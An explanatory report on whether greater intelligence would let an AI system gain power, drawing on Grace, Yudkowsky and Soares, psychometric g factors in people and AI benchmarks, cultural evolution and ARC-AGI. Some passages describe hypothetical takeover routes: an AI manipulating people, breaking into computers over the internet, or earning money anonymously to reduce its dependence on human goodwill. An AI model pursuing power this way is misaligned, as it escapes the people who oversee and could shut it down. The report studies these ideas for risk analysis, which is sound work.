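# Intelligence, cleverness and worldly success: what the difference means for AI risk

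## The question and its terms

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day take control of the future away from humanity. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) breaks their reasoning into three claims ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or an equally permanent loss). The first claim is that machines more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals. The second is that those goals will probably be very bad for people. The third is that the machines will be so much more intelligent than their rivals that they will be able to get their way, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gathering power and resources over time.

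A common objection is that the cleverest people are rarely the richest or the most powerful, so a very clever machine need not be dangerous. *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, gives a blunt version: "Nerds are better at some things, but they don’t run the world." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about physicists in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). The objection is also the title of a 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

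Grace gives the fullest version of it, with some rough figures. People with an IQ of 130, about the top 2.5% of the population, apparently earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be only slightly brighter than their voters. Mensa, which admits people on their test scores, "isn't a major force in the world". Grace also observes that many people who get rich through mental ability do so by displaying it, as writers and comedians do, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should pay at least as well as displaying it, though she allows that this pattern may be an accident of which fields give large rewards to a few winners. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain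 power, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually beat an advantage in those. She presents all this only as a gap in the argument, and still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the objection in a form that combines two claims, one about what clever people can get and one about what they want. He told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, "and they were neither" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*). In a social media post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he added that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence.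 In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) bases the claim about wants on evolution, which gave humans a survival instinct but never acted on AI. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) had already argued, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that a machine could do great harm out of indifference, by taking resources that people need. This report is about what a system could do, not whether it would want to do harm.

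### Three comparisons under one word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligent", which people use for three different comparisons.

One comparison of intelligence is between people. When one of two pupils does better on the same school tests in nearly every subject, her classmates call her the intelligent one. Grace's figures on earnings, politicians and Mensa all make this kind of comparison. They are meant to show how much a higher score adds among members of one species who share most of their abilities.

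People also call someone intelligent for being good at a particular task. A plumber who listens to a wall and then cuts in the right place seems brilliant, but may be hopeless at filling in a tax return. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith gives the example of Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician. Smith writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that on where to have lunch Tao will sound like a fairly smart normal person. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* lists, among arguments that hardly deserve an answer, the one that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. That argument fails because a calculator can do nothing else. The argument that physicists do not run the world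 either is harder to dismiss, because physicists can do many things besides physics.

The remaining comparison is between species. A person can set a baited trap for a mouse. A quick mouse may get away with the bait, but no mouse will set a trap for a person or work out that a person set the trap. Yudkowsky and Soares have this comparison in mind when they reply that they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice.

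How far evidence about people applies to machines depends on the relative sizes of these gaps. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) thought the gap between people was very small. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one with that of a human baby would cost many times as much, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. If he was right, the difference between a professor and a chief executive covers a tiny stretch of the scale, and their careers are weak evidence about intelligence far beyond theirs.

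Grace doubts that people are so alike. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while the step from random moves to amateur play may be anything from 400 to 2,800 points (a guess she takes from an online forum). Machines reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997, so crossing the human range took about four decades. Her figures count against the idea that human performance always falls in a narrow band. But chess is one task, and its best players have practised since childhood while its worst have hardly practised, so people could differ widely in chess ratings but much less in their ability to learn. Good was also guessing when he estimated the cost of machines that nobody knew how to build.

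### The terms, applied to one engineer

An invented example can help distinguish the terms. A structural engineer in her fifties inspects bridges for a regional authority. She learned Portuguese in a year, taught herself to repair clocks, and can usually work out how to approach a problem unlike any she has met before. So she has a good deal of *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones.

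She also does well on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that captures this tendency. Psychologists calculate it from many people's test scores, so it measures how people differ from one another. It doesn't apply to a mouse, and an AI model's results on the same tests need not correlate the way people's do. General intelligence is a broader concept that can in principle apply to any of the three.

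*Skill* is how well someone or something performs a given task now, however that performance came about. The engineer's spreadsheet adds up bridge loads more reliably than she does, so it has greater skill at addition, although it has never learned anything. *Expertise* is high skill in one field, built by long practice and accumulated knowledge. The engineer built hers over thirty years of work on steel bridges. If the authority moved her to hospital heating systems, she would start again as a beginner, and her general intelligence would show in how quickly she learned.

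She lacks *social competence*, the ability to read, persuade, lead and win the trust of people. She talks over clients and notices too late that a meeting has turned against her, and two promotions have gone to colleagues who know less about steel. Partly as a result, her *success*, meaning what a person has attained in income, rank or office, is middling. Success also depends on luck, background and motive, and she may never have wanted to manage anyone. It can take different forms, too. Gizmodo replied to LeCun that Einstein was a worldwide celebrity, whatever he lacked in money and office.

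*Power* is the capacity to bring about outcomes in the world, including through resources and authority that others grant. The engineer has more of it than one would guess from her salary. No bridge in the region opens without her signature, and she can close a road that a minister would like to keep open, because contractors, police and courts honour her signature. If she lost her licence, she would have no say over any bridge, though she would know as much about them as before.

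The machine most like the engineer is a *capable reasoner*, a system very strong at technical and abstract problems, whatever its social competence. A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which I. J. Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an *intelligence explosion* would follow. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next easier, until AI far exceeds human ability.

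### From intelligence to power in two steps

People who infer danger from intelligence usually assume first that a generally intelligent system will have a wide range of abilities, and then that those abilities will give it power. The objection about nerds and physicists can apply to either assumption, and one can be false even if the other is true.

The supposition about a wide range of abilities fails if engineers build a system that outclasses everyone at mathematics but remains ordinary, or worse, at dealing with people. The definition of superintelligence does not rule this out. By definition, a system that exceeds humans in virtually all domains also exceeds them at persuasion and leadership, but that leaves open whether anyone will build such a system or only a capable reasoner. ITWeb's opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* complains that the word "superintelligence"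 risks merging distinct capacities into one property that can simply be increased. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further and calls the idea incoherent as people usually conceive of it.

The range may also be wide without extending far above the human level in every field. Grace points out that nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. She thinks it is an open question how much room for improvement remains in the fields that matter for power, though she guesses a lot. Smith suspects that AI may never get much better at recommending lunch than the most thoughtful humans are. He also quotes a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections, because elections depend so much on chance.

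A system that is good at everything may still fail to gain power. Grace describes a world full of capable AI systems that own no property, cast no votes and draw no wages, and that people generally treat with suspicion. Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which other people have to give. It also matters how far a system surpasses people. Good compared machines with the single cleverest person, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion that leads to systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole", a much higher standard. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant scientist John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would presumably not have made the work quick either, though many copies of it working together might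 have.

Experience so far gives the doubters some support. Smith, writing in 2026, reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, yet most people live basically the same lives as before. Narayanan, interviewed in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, attributes this to the many bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes, and expects them to take decades to clear. But most of these bottlenecks slow down businesses that are trying to put a product to use with everyone's consent, so they are weaker evidence about a system that acts without asking. Even in Grace's own picture of powerless AI, the systems speak very persuasively, and there is a constant risk that people will simply hand them power. If AI systems turn out to be socially competent, they may be able to obtain the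 authority they lack.

Serious harm may not require both steps, however. A burglar who can open any lock doesn't need to be charming or able to run a company, and an AI system with a narrow set of abilities might likewise do great damage without anyone's trust. Grace's outline of the case for AI risk allows for this when it mentions highly destructive ideas that may be within reach of minds only slightly more capable than ours. The ITWeb piece describes a more ordinary route, in which people give an unreliable system access and authority and then fail to monitor it. In that case the system's power comes entirely from people, and it need not be especially clever.

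Anyone reassured by the obscurity of physicists therefore has to address the narrow route as well as the broad one. The careers of executives and rulers are mainly evidence about whether ability brings power, while trials of AI models as shopkeepers and persuaders are mainly evidence about how wide the models' abilities are. Attacks on computer networks are the best test of how much harm a narrow set of abilities can do.

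## Humans compared with mice: charisma as a product of the brain

Yudkowsky compared humans with other animals in a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, long before his book with Soares. He describes a world about five million years ago in which predators had claws and their prey had horns, shells or poison. The ancestors of humans were soft and had none of these. An observer could have given good reasons why they would never cut with steel, since there were no steel blades lying about and no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal. Humans made steel anyway, by using tools to build better tools. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake as the observer when they say that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet unless someone first built it a robot body.

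Yudkowsky blames the mistake partly on the word "intelligence". People who hear it tend to think of book smarts, and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't cope outside a university. They then object that success takes more than intelligence, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that an AI would have no money. Yudkowsky answers that charisma is produced by the brain, and that people invented both guns and money, which works only among those who believe in it. He therefore thinks people should picture an ordinary human when they hear "intelligence", and judge its power by what humans have done, such as curing smallpox and walking on the moon.

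These answers differ because charisma is something one person's brain does, whereas guns and money took a great many brains a very long time to develop. A brilliant person without a gun is still at the mercy of a dull person who has one. The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's comparison concerns his quick move from what a brain can do to what humanity has done.

In the 2025 restatement, *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians, chief executives and pop stars do better in the world than nerds. They repeat the remark about kidneys and add that much of what makes a person charismatic happens unconsciously. They take the difference between humans and mice to be "the whole package", including an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears and a soldier's ability to aim a rifle.

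If charm is something that brains compute, a machine could in principle have it too, so the argument removes one bad reason for feeling safe. But a machine with some of the brain's abilities won't necessarily have the others. A phone can recognise its owner's face, as a brain can, but it can't smell. Humans inherit the capacity for both engineering and charm because evolution built both into one animal, while a company can build whichever ability is easier or sells better. Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore answered the objection about nerds only for machines that have all of these abilities, not for a capable reasoner that lacks some of them.

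### Whether abilities can come apart

Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) gives a toy model of a world in which specialists beat all-rounders. The model has only three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score on any one of them greatly reduces it. A system with scores of (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, one with (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and one with (100, 5, 5), a superb manipulator with little grasp of space or science, has 2,500. If all three systems took the same effort to build, anyone who wanted the most power for that effort would build the manipulator.

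The result depends on how much effort each system takes, and Armstrong made up those amounts for the example. If a balanced system with (14, 14, 14) took no more effort than the manipulator, it would be stronger, at 2,744. He also has to assume that nobody can simply join specialists together. In his example, combining a (100, 5, 5) with a (5, 100, 5) produces a (21, 21, 5), which at 2,205 is weaker than either of its parts. He doesn't claim that the real world is like this. He still thinks general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry, and his usual picture of a dangerous AI is a network of specialists that works well.

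Because the formula weights the three scores equally, it also gives 2,500 to a system with (5, 5, 100), a capable reasoner without charm. People who say that nerds don't run the world would reject that result because they think social ability counts for more. Armstrong's model can't settle whether they are right, but it shows that a system with lopsided abilities can still be powerful.

In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai compared the (100, 5, 5) system to Hitler, who was very good at taking power but stupid about what to do with it. Dai added that even a narrow tool becomes this kind of system once a person uses it, because the person supplies the missing abilities. A lopsided machine may therefore need only one human partner, who could be a willing criminal or an employee who doesn't ask questions. Dai also offered some evidence that a general ability to learn is worth a lot. Humans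 can learn chemical engineering and thousands of other trades, even though evolution never produced an animal specialised in chemical engineering.

The evidence about g in people also favours generality. David Krakauer reviews it in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) before applying the same idea to machines (AGI means artificial general intelligence). A single factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests, and test sets compiled by different psychologists yield nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95. There is also evidence for a similar factor in mice, but that factor only describes how mice differ from one another.

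The same figures leave about half of the variation unexplained, so g remains open to some criticism. Howard Gardner, whose theory of multiple intelligences counts skill with people as a separate intelligence, objected that a single factor blends abilities that should be kept apart. Robert Sternberg objected that it favours analytical reasoning over the creative and practical kinds. Both can accept that test scores correlate while disputing how much of a person's ability the tests and the factor capture.

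Psychologists also disagree about what the factor is. It might be a real capacity that makes people good at many things, or it might only summarise many separate processes that overlap or help one another develop, as a price index summarises prices without causing them. The difference has large practical consequences for machines, because a company that improves its model's mathematics will tend to improve its negotiating too if both depend on one capacity. If the factor is only a summary, the company could improve the model's mathematics for years without improving its negotiating.

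### A general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the pupils and benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as the exams. One common method, principal component analysis, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer applied it to 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. He put the benchmarks on a common scale, so that each contributed one unit of variance, and the best weighted sum captured about 4.5 of the five units, or 90%.

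Other studies also find a large general factor, though usually a smaller one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 large language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies. One found several distinct factors among 29 models, and the other found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the figure at about half, using a much more varied set of tests. The methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that the factor looks biggest when the tests are few and similar.

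Part of the pattern comes from progress over time. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2020 at nearly everything, so any collection that spans those years will show strong correlations, whatever the cause. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The general factor then captured 77% instead of 90%, so most of it remained, though the sample was small.

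He also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four later ones, some of them designed to reason at length before answering. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. One would also expect some decline from comparing models of similar age. In a separate comparison of benchmarks, Epoch AI warns that tests covering a narrow range of release dates may well rank models differently.

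The disagreement about the cause of g also applies to AI models. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, with a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because their customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The small second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at taking actions with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. That fits Anthropic's known focus on programming agents, although the component was barely distinguishable from noise. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds one general factor,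 along with links between particular tests that this factor doesn't explain, such as a tendency for models that do well on a common-sense test to do worse on a truthfulness test.

I think AI models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning superb at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. The technical blog of ADELE, a project that prefers to define AI abilities in advance, says that nobody can consistently believe both claims. But the first claim comes from comparing models with each other, and the second from comparing one model's performance across tasks. Suppose every model on the market was good at algebra and bad at calming an angry customer. If the better models were better at both, a strong general factor would appear, even though every model was still jagged.

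For the same reason, the factor can't show that a technically strong model will be charming. The benchmarks that carry the most weight in Epoch AI's main component test science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games. Scores on these benchmarks are correlated, so a model that is good at one is probably good at the rest. None of them tests whether a model can win a stranger's trust, and only direct trials of persuasion can measure anything close to that.

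Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler answer to the point about separate abilities, and it doesn't require settling any of this. They give it in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page of their book's supplement. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be meaningless to ask which is cleverer. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally clever.

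This works as a reply to people who say that nobody can compare a machine with a human at all. It is a weaker guide to power, because some skills matter more than others. If the first sister's one skill is getting a bank to lend money, and her sister's two thousand are solving different kinds of crossword, the first sister will be the one who can buy a house. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to say that what matters is whether AI surpasses humans at skills "of immense practical importance". That is a better test than counting skills, but applying it requires knowing which skills bring power, and whether a system that lacks one of them can make up for it with others.

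### Culture as the source of human dominance

The comparison with mice also assumes that humans dominate other animals because each human is cleverer. Many researchers who study cultural evolution think this is mostly wrong, and that people are powerful because they copy one another and so accumulate knowledge that no one person could have worked out.

Their best-known example is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who set out in 1860 to cross the interior of Australia. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes how, on the return journey, they and their companion John King ran out of food and got stuck at Cooper's Creek. The local Yandruwandha people, who were living well there, gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke quarrelled with the Yandruwandha and drove them off by firing his pistol. The three men then gathered nardoo and made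 their own cakes. They felt full but grew steadily weaker, because nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha made it safe by roasting the spores, grinding them with water and exposing the cakes to ash, but the explorers hadn't learned the whole procedure. Burke and Wills died. King went back to the Yandruwandha, who kept him alive until a rescue party came months later.

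In a lecture on his book *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich (2016) says of the explorers that "no general intelligence bailed them out". They couldn't find water, make fishing hooks or hunt effectively, all of which any local adolescent could do. The Yandruwandha didn't need a genius to invent the recipe either. Henrich argues that procedures like this grow by small accidental improvements that people copy, often without knowing why they work. The BBC article's example is cassava, a root that releases cyanide unless people scrape, grate, wash, boil, rest and bake it. South American cooks who follow all the steps say they do so because it is their culture. A clever cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless might slowly poison her family.

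*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) contrasts this account with that of the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They hold that humans spread across the world because they can reason about cause and effect and so improvise tools and traps wherever they go, with learning from others as a valuable extra. Boyd and colleagues reply with the example of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845, which had two ships, a picked crew and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island and everyone died, though the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived. But Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen fewer than ten, so local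 knowledge wasn't the only difference.

The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a cleaner case, because the people and the place stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older members, who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these things and could have used them, but for about forty years they couldn't work out how to make them. Around 1862 another group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and showed them how.

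These stories show that individual intelligence is not enough, but not that it is unimportant. A mouse could spend its whole life among the Yandruwandha and never learn to bake a nardoo cake. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tried to measure how much individual reasoning and shared knowledge each contribute. They gave students 45 minutes to build a virtual totem pole in a computer game, which required discovering a long series of tools, each made from earlier ones. Only 18% of those who worked alone succeeded, against 87% of those in groups of six who could see one another's recipes, and the groups' average score was eight times as high. Derex and Boyd also had simple programs play the game by trying combinations at random. Groups of six programs that shared what they found did only about half as well as a student working alone, and groups of students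 scored fifteen times as much as groups of programs. Reasoning and sharing both helped, and each made the other more valuable. However, random programs are a poor stand-in for apes, and Derex and Boyd admit that the students could rely on everyday intuitions about how objects work, which would have helped them less in building a real kayak.

If that is right, Yudkowsky can reply that learning from others is also something human brains do and mouse brains don't, so it belongs in the package. But then the comparison is weaker evidence about machines. A LessWrong post, *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, suggests that humans are just intelligent enough for complex language, and that the rest of their power comes from the knowledge they have pooled through it. If so, an AI far cleverer than people would not gain the same advantage over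 them, because people already have language. Grace points to pairs of species in which the more intelligent one has no control over the other. Elephants, for example, do not control gnats, though they should if power were proportional to intelligence. One especially useful ability that humans have and elephants lack would explain why humans control mice but elephants don't control gnats.

Grace explains what this means for AI by comparing two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and it may take her all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of other people, including Alice. A machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else would therefore be in Alice's position. A machine twice as clever as anyone alive could buy a bigger share of the technology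 that everyone else uses, but that technology would not be twice as good.

She allows an exception for problems on which a whole society does no better than its best member. If no living mathematician can solve a certain problem, humanity can't solve it either, so the first machine to solve it has overtaken humanity in that respect while only slightly surpassing one person. This may often be the case in mathematics, but the Manhattan Project achieved more than its best member could have alone.

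### What machines can inherit

But unlike Alice, a language model starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, because developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing. For example, anyone can now read a BBC article that gives the steps for making nardoo safe, which Burke and Wills lacked. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at extracting information from this accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, the cultural account implies that AI systems are in a stronger position than a comparison of individual brains would suggest.

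How much better depends on what people have written down. Franklin's ships carried a large library, but the crew starved because nothing in it taught them to live like the Netsilik. Grace notes that people also pick up knowledge by copying habits and by using equipment that embodies other people's work. A factory owner benefits from the ideas that went into the machines without being able to explain them. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, players who could see the tools others had made, but not how they made them, scored less than half as much as players who could see the recipes. Text gives a model the equivalent of recipes for mathematics and programming, where people publish their working, but not for crafts that people learn by working alongside someone.

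Machines may also build up a culture of their own. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, which can share what they learn through written notes or pass it to later versions through training. Henrich argues that larger and better-connected populations keep and improve more skills. In a laboratory test he describes, people learned a difficult image-editing task from the previous "generation" of players. After ten generations, everyone who could learn from five predecessors was better at the task than everyone who had learned from one. By that reasoning, a large population of AI models that share everything should improve fast.

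A thousand copies of one model may discover less than a thousand different people would, though, because identical copies that read all of one another's notes might keep trying the same ideas. In Derex and Boyd's groups, five players out of six on average contributed at least one discovery that was new to their group. Groups that stayed partly separate did at least as well as fully connected ones, probably because they explored more of the possibilities before sharing. Developers could counter this problem by giving the copies different tasks or by mixing models from different companies, so it is a reason to expect less from numbers alone, not a firm limit.

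Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) addresses the same problem by comparing humans with lions. Humans keep lions in zoos and have hunted them to the edge of extinction, and Alexander says that intelligence is the only advantage people have over them. He then raises the objection that a single human among a pack of lions, with nothing to build from, "is going to get ripped to shreds", so a single superintelligence among humans might do no better. Alexander answers that the superintelligence could use all of human civilisation. It would have banks, telephones and people within reach from the start, which the human among the lions does not.

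Alexander describes two ways of using them. The first is to manipulate people. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine AI as a nerdy human who is brilliant with technology but socially inept, because persuasion is a skill like any other and a superintelligence might learn it. But a machine might also never learn it, which is the same gap as in the argument about kidneys. The second way needs no charm. An AI could break into computers over the internet, or earn money as the inventor of Bitcoin did. He published his design under the name Satoshi Nakamoto and became enormously rich without anyone knowing who he was. Nakamoto is a single success picked from a very large number of people with clever ideas, so his fortune shows only that this can happen. He also needed many thousands of people to decide that his coins were worth having.

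Civilisation also gives people ways to control AI that lions don't have over humans. People can cut off a computer's electricity and deny AI systems the rights they would need, as in Grace's picture of powerless AI. The Yandruwandha were thriving at Cooper's Creek, but their society was no use to Burke once he had driven them away, while King lived because they took him in. An AI system that depended on people's goodwill would be in King's position. One that could break into computers would depend on goodwill much less, because anyone with the right password can control a computer.

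## ARC-AGI: a test meant to separate intelligence from skill

Any Yandruwandha adolescent could find more food at Cooper's Creek than Burke and Wills could, because he had practised since childhood and the explorers had only weeks to learn. It would be a mistake to infer from this that he was more intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), argues that people make a similar mistake when they judge machines' intelligence by how well they perform. Developers can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it huge amounts of practice. Chollet therefore proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

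Chess is Chollet's main example of built-in knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need most of human reasoning, including planning and learning, to play chess well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves, but neither the machine nor its methods were useful outside similar board games. Its play was evidence only of its engineers' intelligence. A person who plays chess well, though, is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things.

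Practice can have the same effect. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2, a team video game, and Five then beat some of the world's best players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. Five had also learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### Learning efficiency as a formula

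Chollet turns the idea into a formula. For each task, it combines four quantities:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He then averages the results over many tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value more.

Suppose two learners who know nothing about a task both reach a skill of 80, and the task's generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The fast learner needed 10 units of experience and the slow learner needed 100. The fast learner's result is 80 × 0.5 ÷ 10, or 4, and the slow learner's is 0.4. A third learner also reaches 80 after 10 units of experience, but she started with 90 units of relevant knowledge from years of playing a similar game. Her result is also 0.4, because her prior knowledge is added to her experience. An examiner who saw only the final skill levels would rate all three learners equally.

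Generalisation difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the simplest rule that works on the practice examples has to change before it works in the test. In Chollet's example, a learner is shown two points on a line, with the answer "no" at −0.75 and "yes" at 0.15. One of the shortest rules that fits is "yes above zero", but the answer at the next point, −0.1, is also "yes". A learner that remembered both points and copied the answer of the nearer one would have been right. If the shortest rule from the practice examples still works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and the system gets no credit for intelligence however high its score.

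Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves each task, and there is no general method for finding that. The result also depends on which tasks are averaged, so a system could be very intelligent over a set of puzzles and not at all over a set of negotiations. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized some 70 others as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficient learning.

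### How much practice explains in people

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of human expertise also comes from practice. In the early 1990s Anders Ericsson and his colleagues proposed that experts differ mainly in how much deliberate practice they have done, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), which combined 157 results from more than 11,000 people. Practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) puts the overall figure at about 12%. Even the 26% for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is substantial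 but leaves most of the differences unexplained.

The figure for professions measures how well hours of practice predict which people in a study perform better, not whether they need training. If every surgeon in a hospital had practised for ten years, practice would explain none of the differences between them, though none of them could operate without it. Studies also measure practice and performance imperfectly, which lowers the percentages. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016) accepts that these errors account for some of the unexplained variance, but finds that practice explains well under half of the variance under a wide range of assumptions about them.

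Ericsson (2016) objected to how Macnamara and her colleagues chose which results to count. In their later work on sports, which used the same procedure, he found that 9 of the 52 results weren't pure measures of practice. They had also left out two estimates, from studies comparing international with national athletes, in which coach-led individual training correlated with performance at about 0.9. If he is right, the true share in sports may be well above 18%.

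People learn at very different speeds. Master-level chess players have put in anywhere from slightly over 3,000 hours of deliberate practice to more than 23,000. Better coaching or an earlier start may explain some of that gap, so it isn't a pure measure of intelligence. But even the slowest of them had to reach master level within one lifetime, which limits how much skill a person can gain through sheer practice. Five's 45,000 years of training come to nearly 400 million hours, roughly 17,000 times as much as the most practised of those masters. A human expert's skill is therefore some evidence of an ability to learn, while a machine's may be evidence of little more than how much training it had.

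### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old rules shouldn't help much.

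In a simple puzzle, the first example might be a five-by-five black grid with one red cell in the top row. In the output, the red cell is at the bottom of the same column. The rule could be to turn the grid upside down, to move red cells four places down, or to let them fall. In the second example, a grey bar crosses the middle row, and the red cell ends up just above the bar. The first two rules would have put it at the bottom again, so only the falling rule fits. The test grid then has a red block two cells wide, with a single grey cell beneath its left half. Most people will leave the whole block resting on the grey cell, because they assume that an object holds together when it moves.

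Chollet lets the ARC-AGI puzzles rely on "core knowledge", which he thinks people are born with or acquire very early. It covers objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles require no language or schooling, so that people and machines start from knowledge that is as similar as possible.

The test remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that a competition that year raised the best score on its private puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, still short of the 85% target. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the competition showed the need for a harder version. Soon after the competition ended, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did very well on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and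 GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder. Cognizant's researchers designed a tiny model around the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A model that can only do ARC puzzles can therefore score well on a test of general intelligence if its designers build in the right structure, though that structure helps less when the puzzles change.

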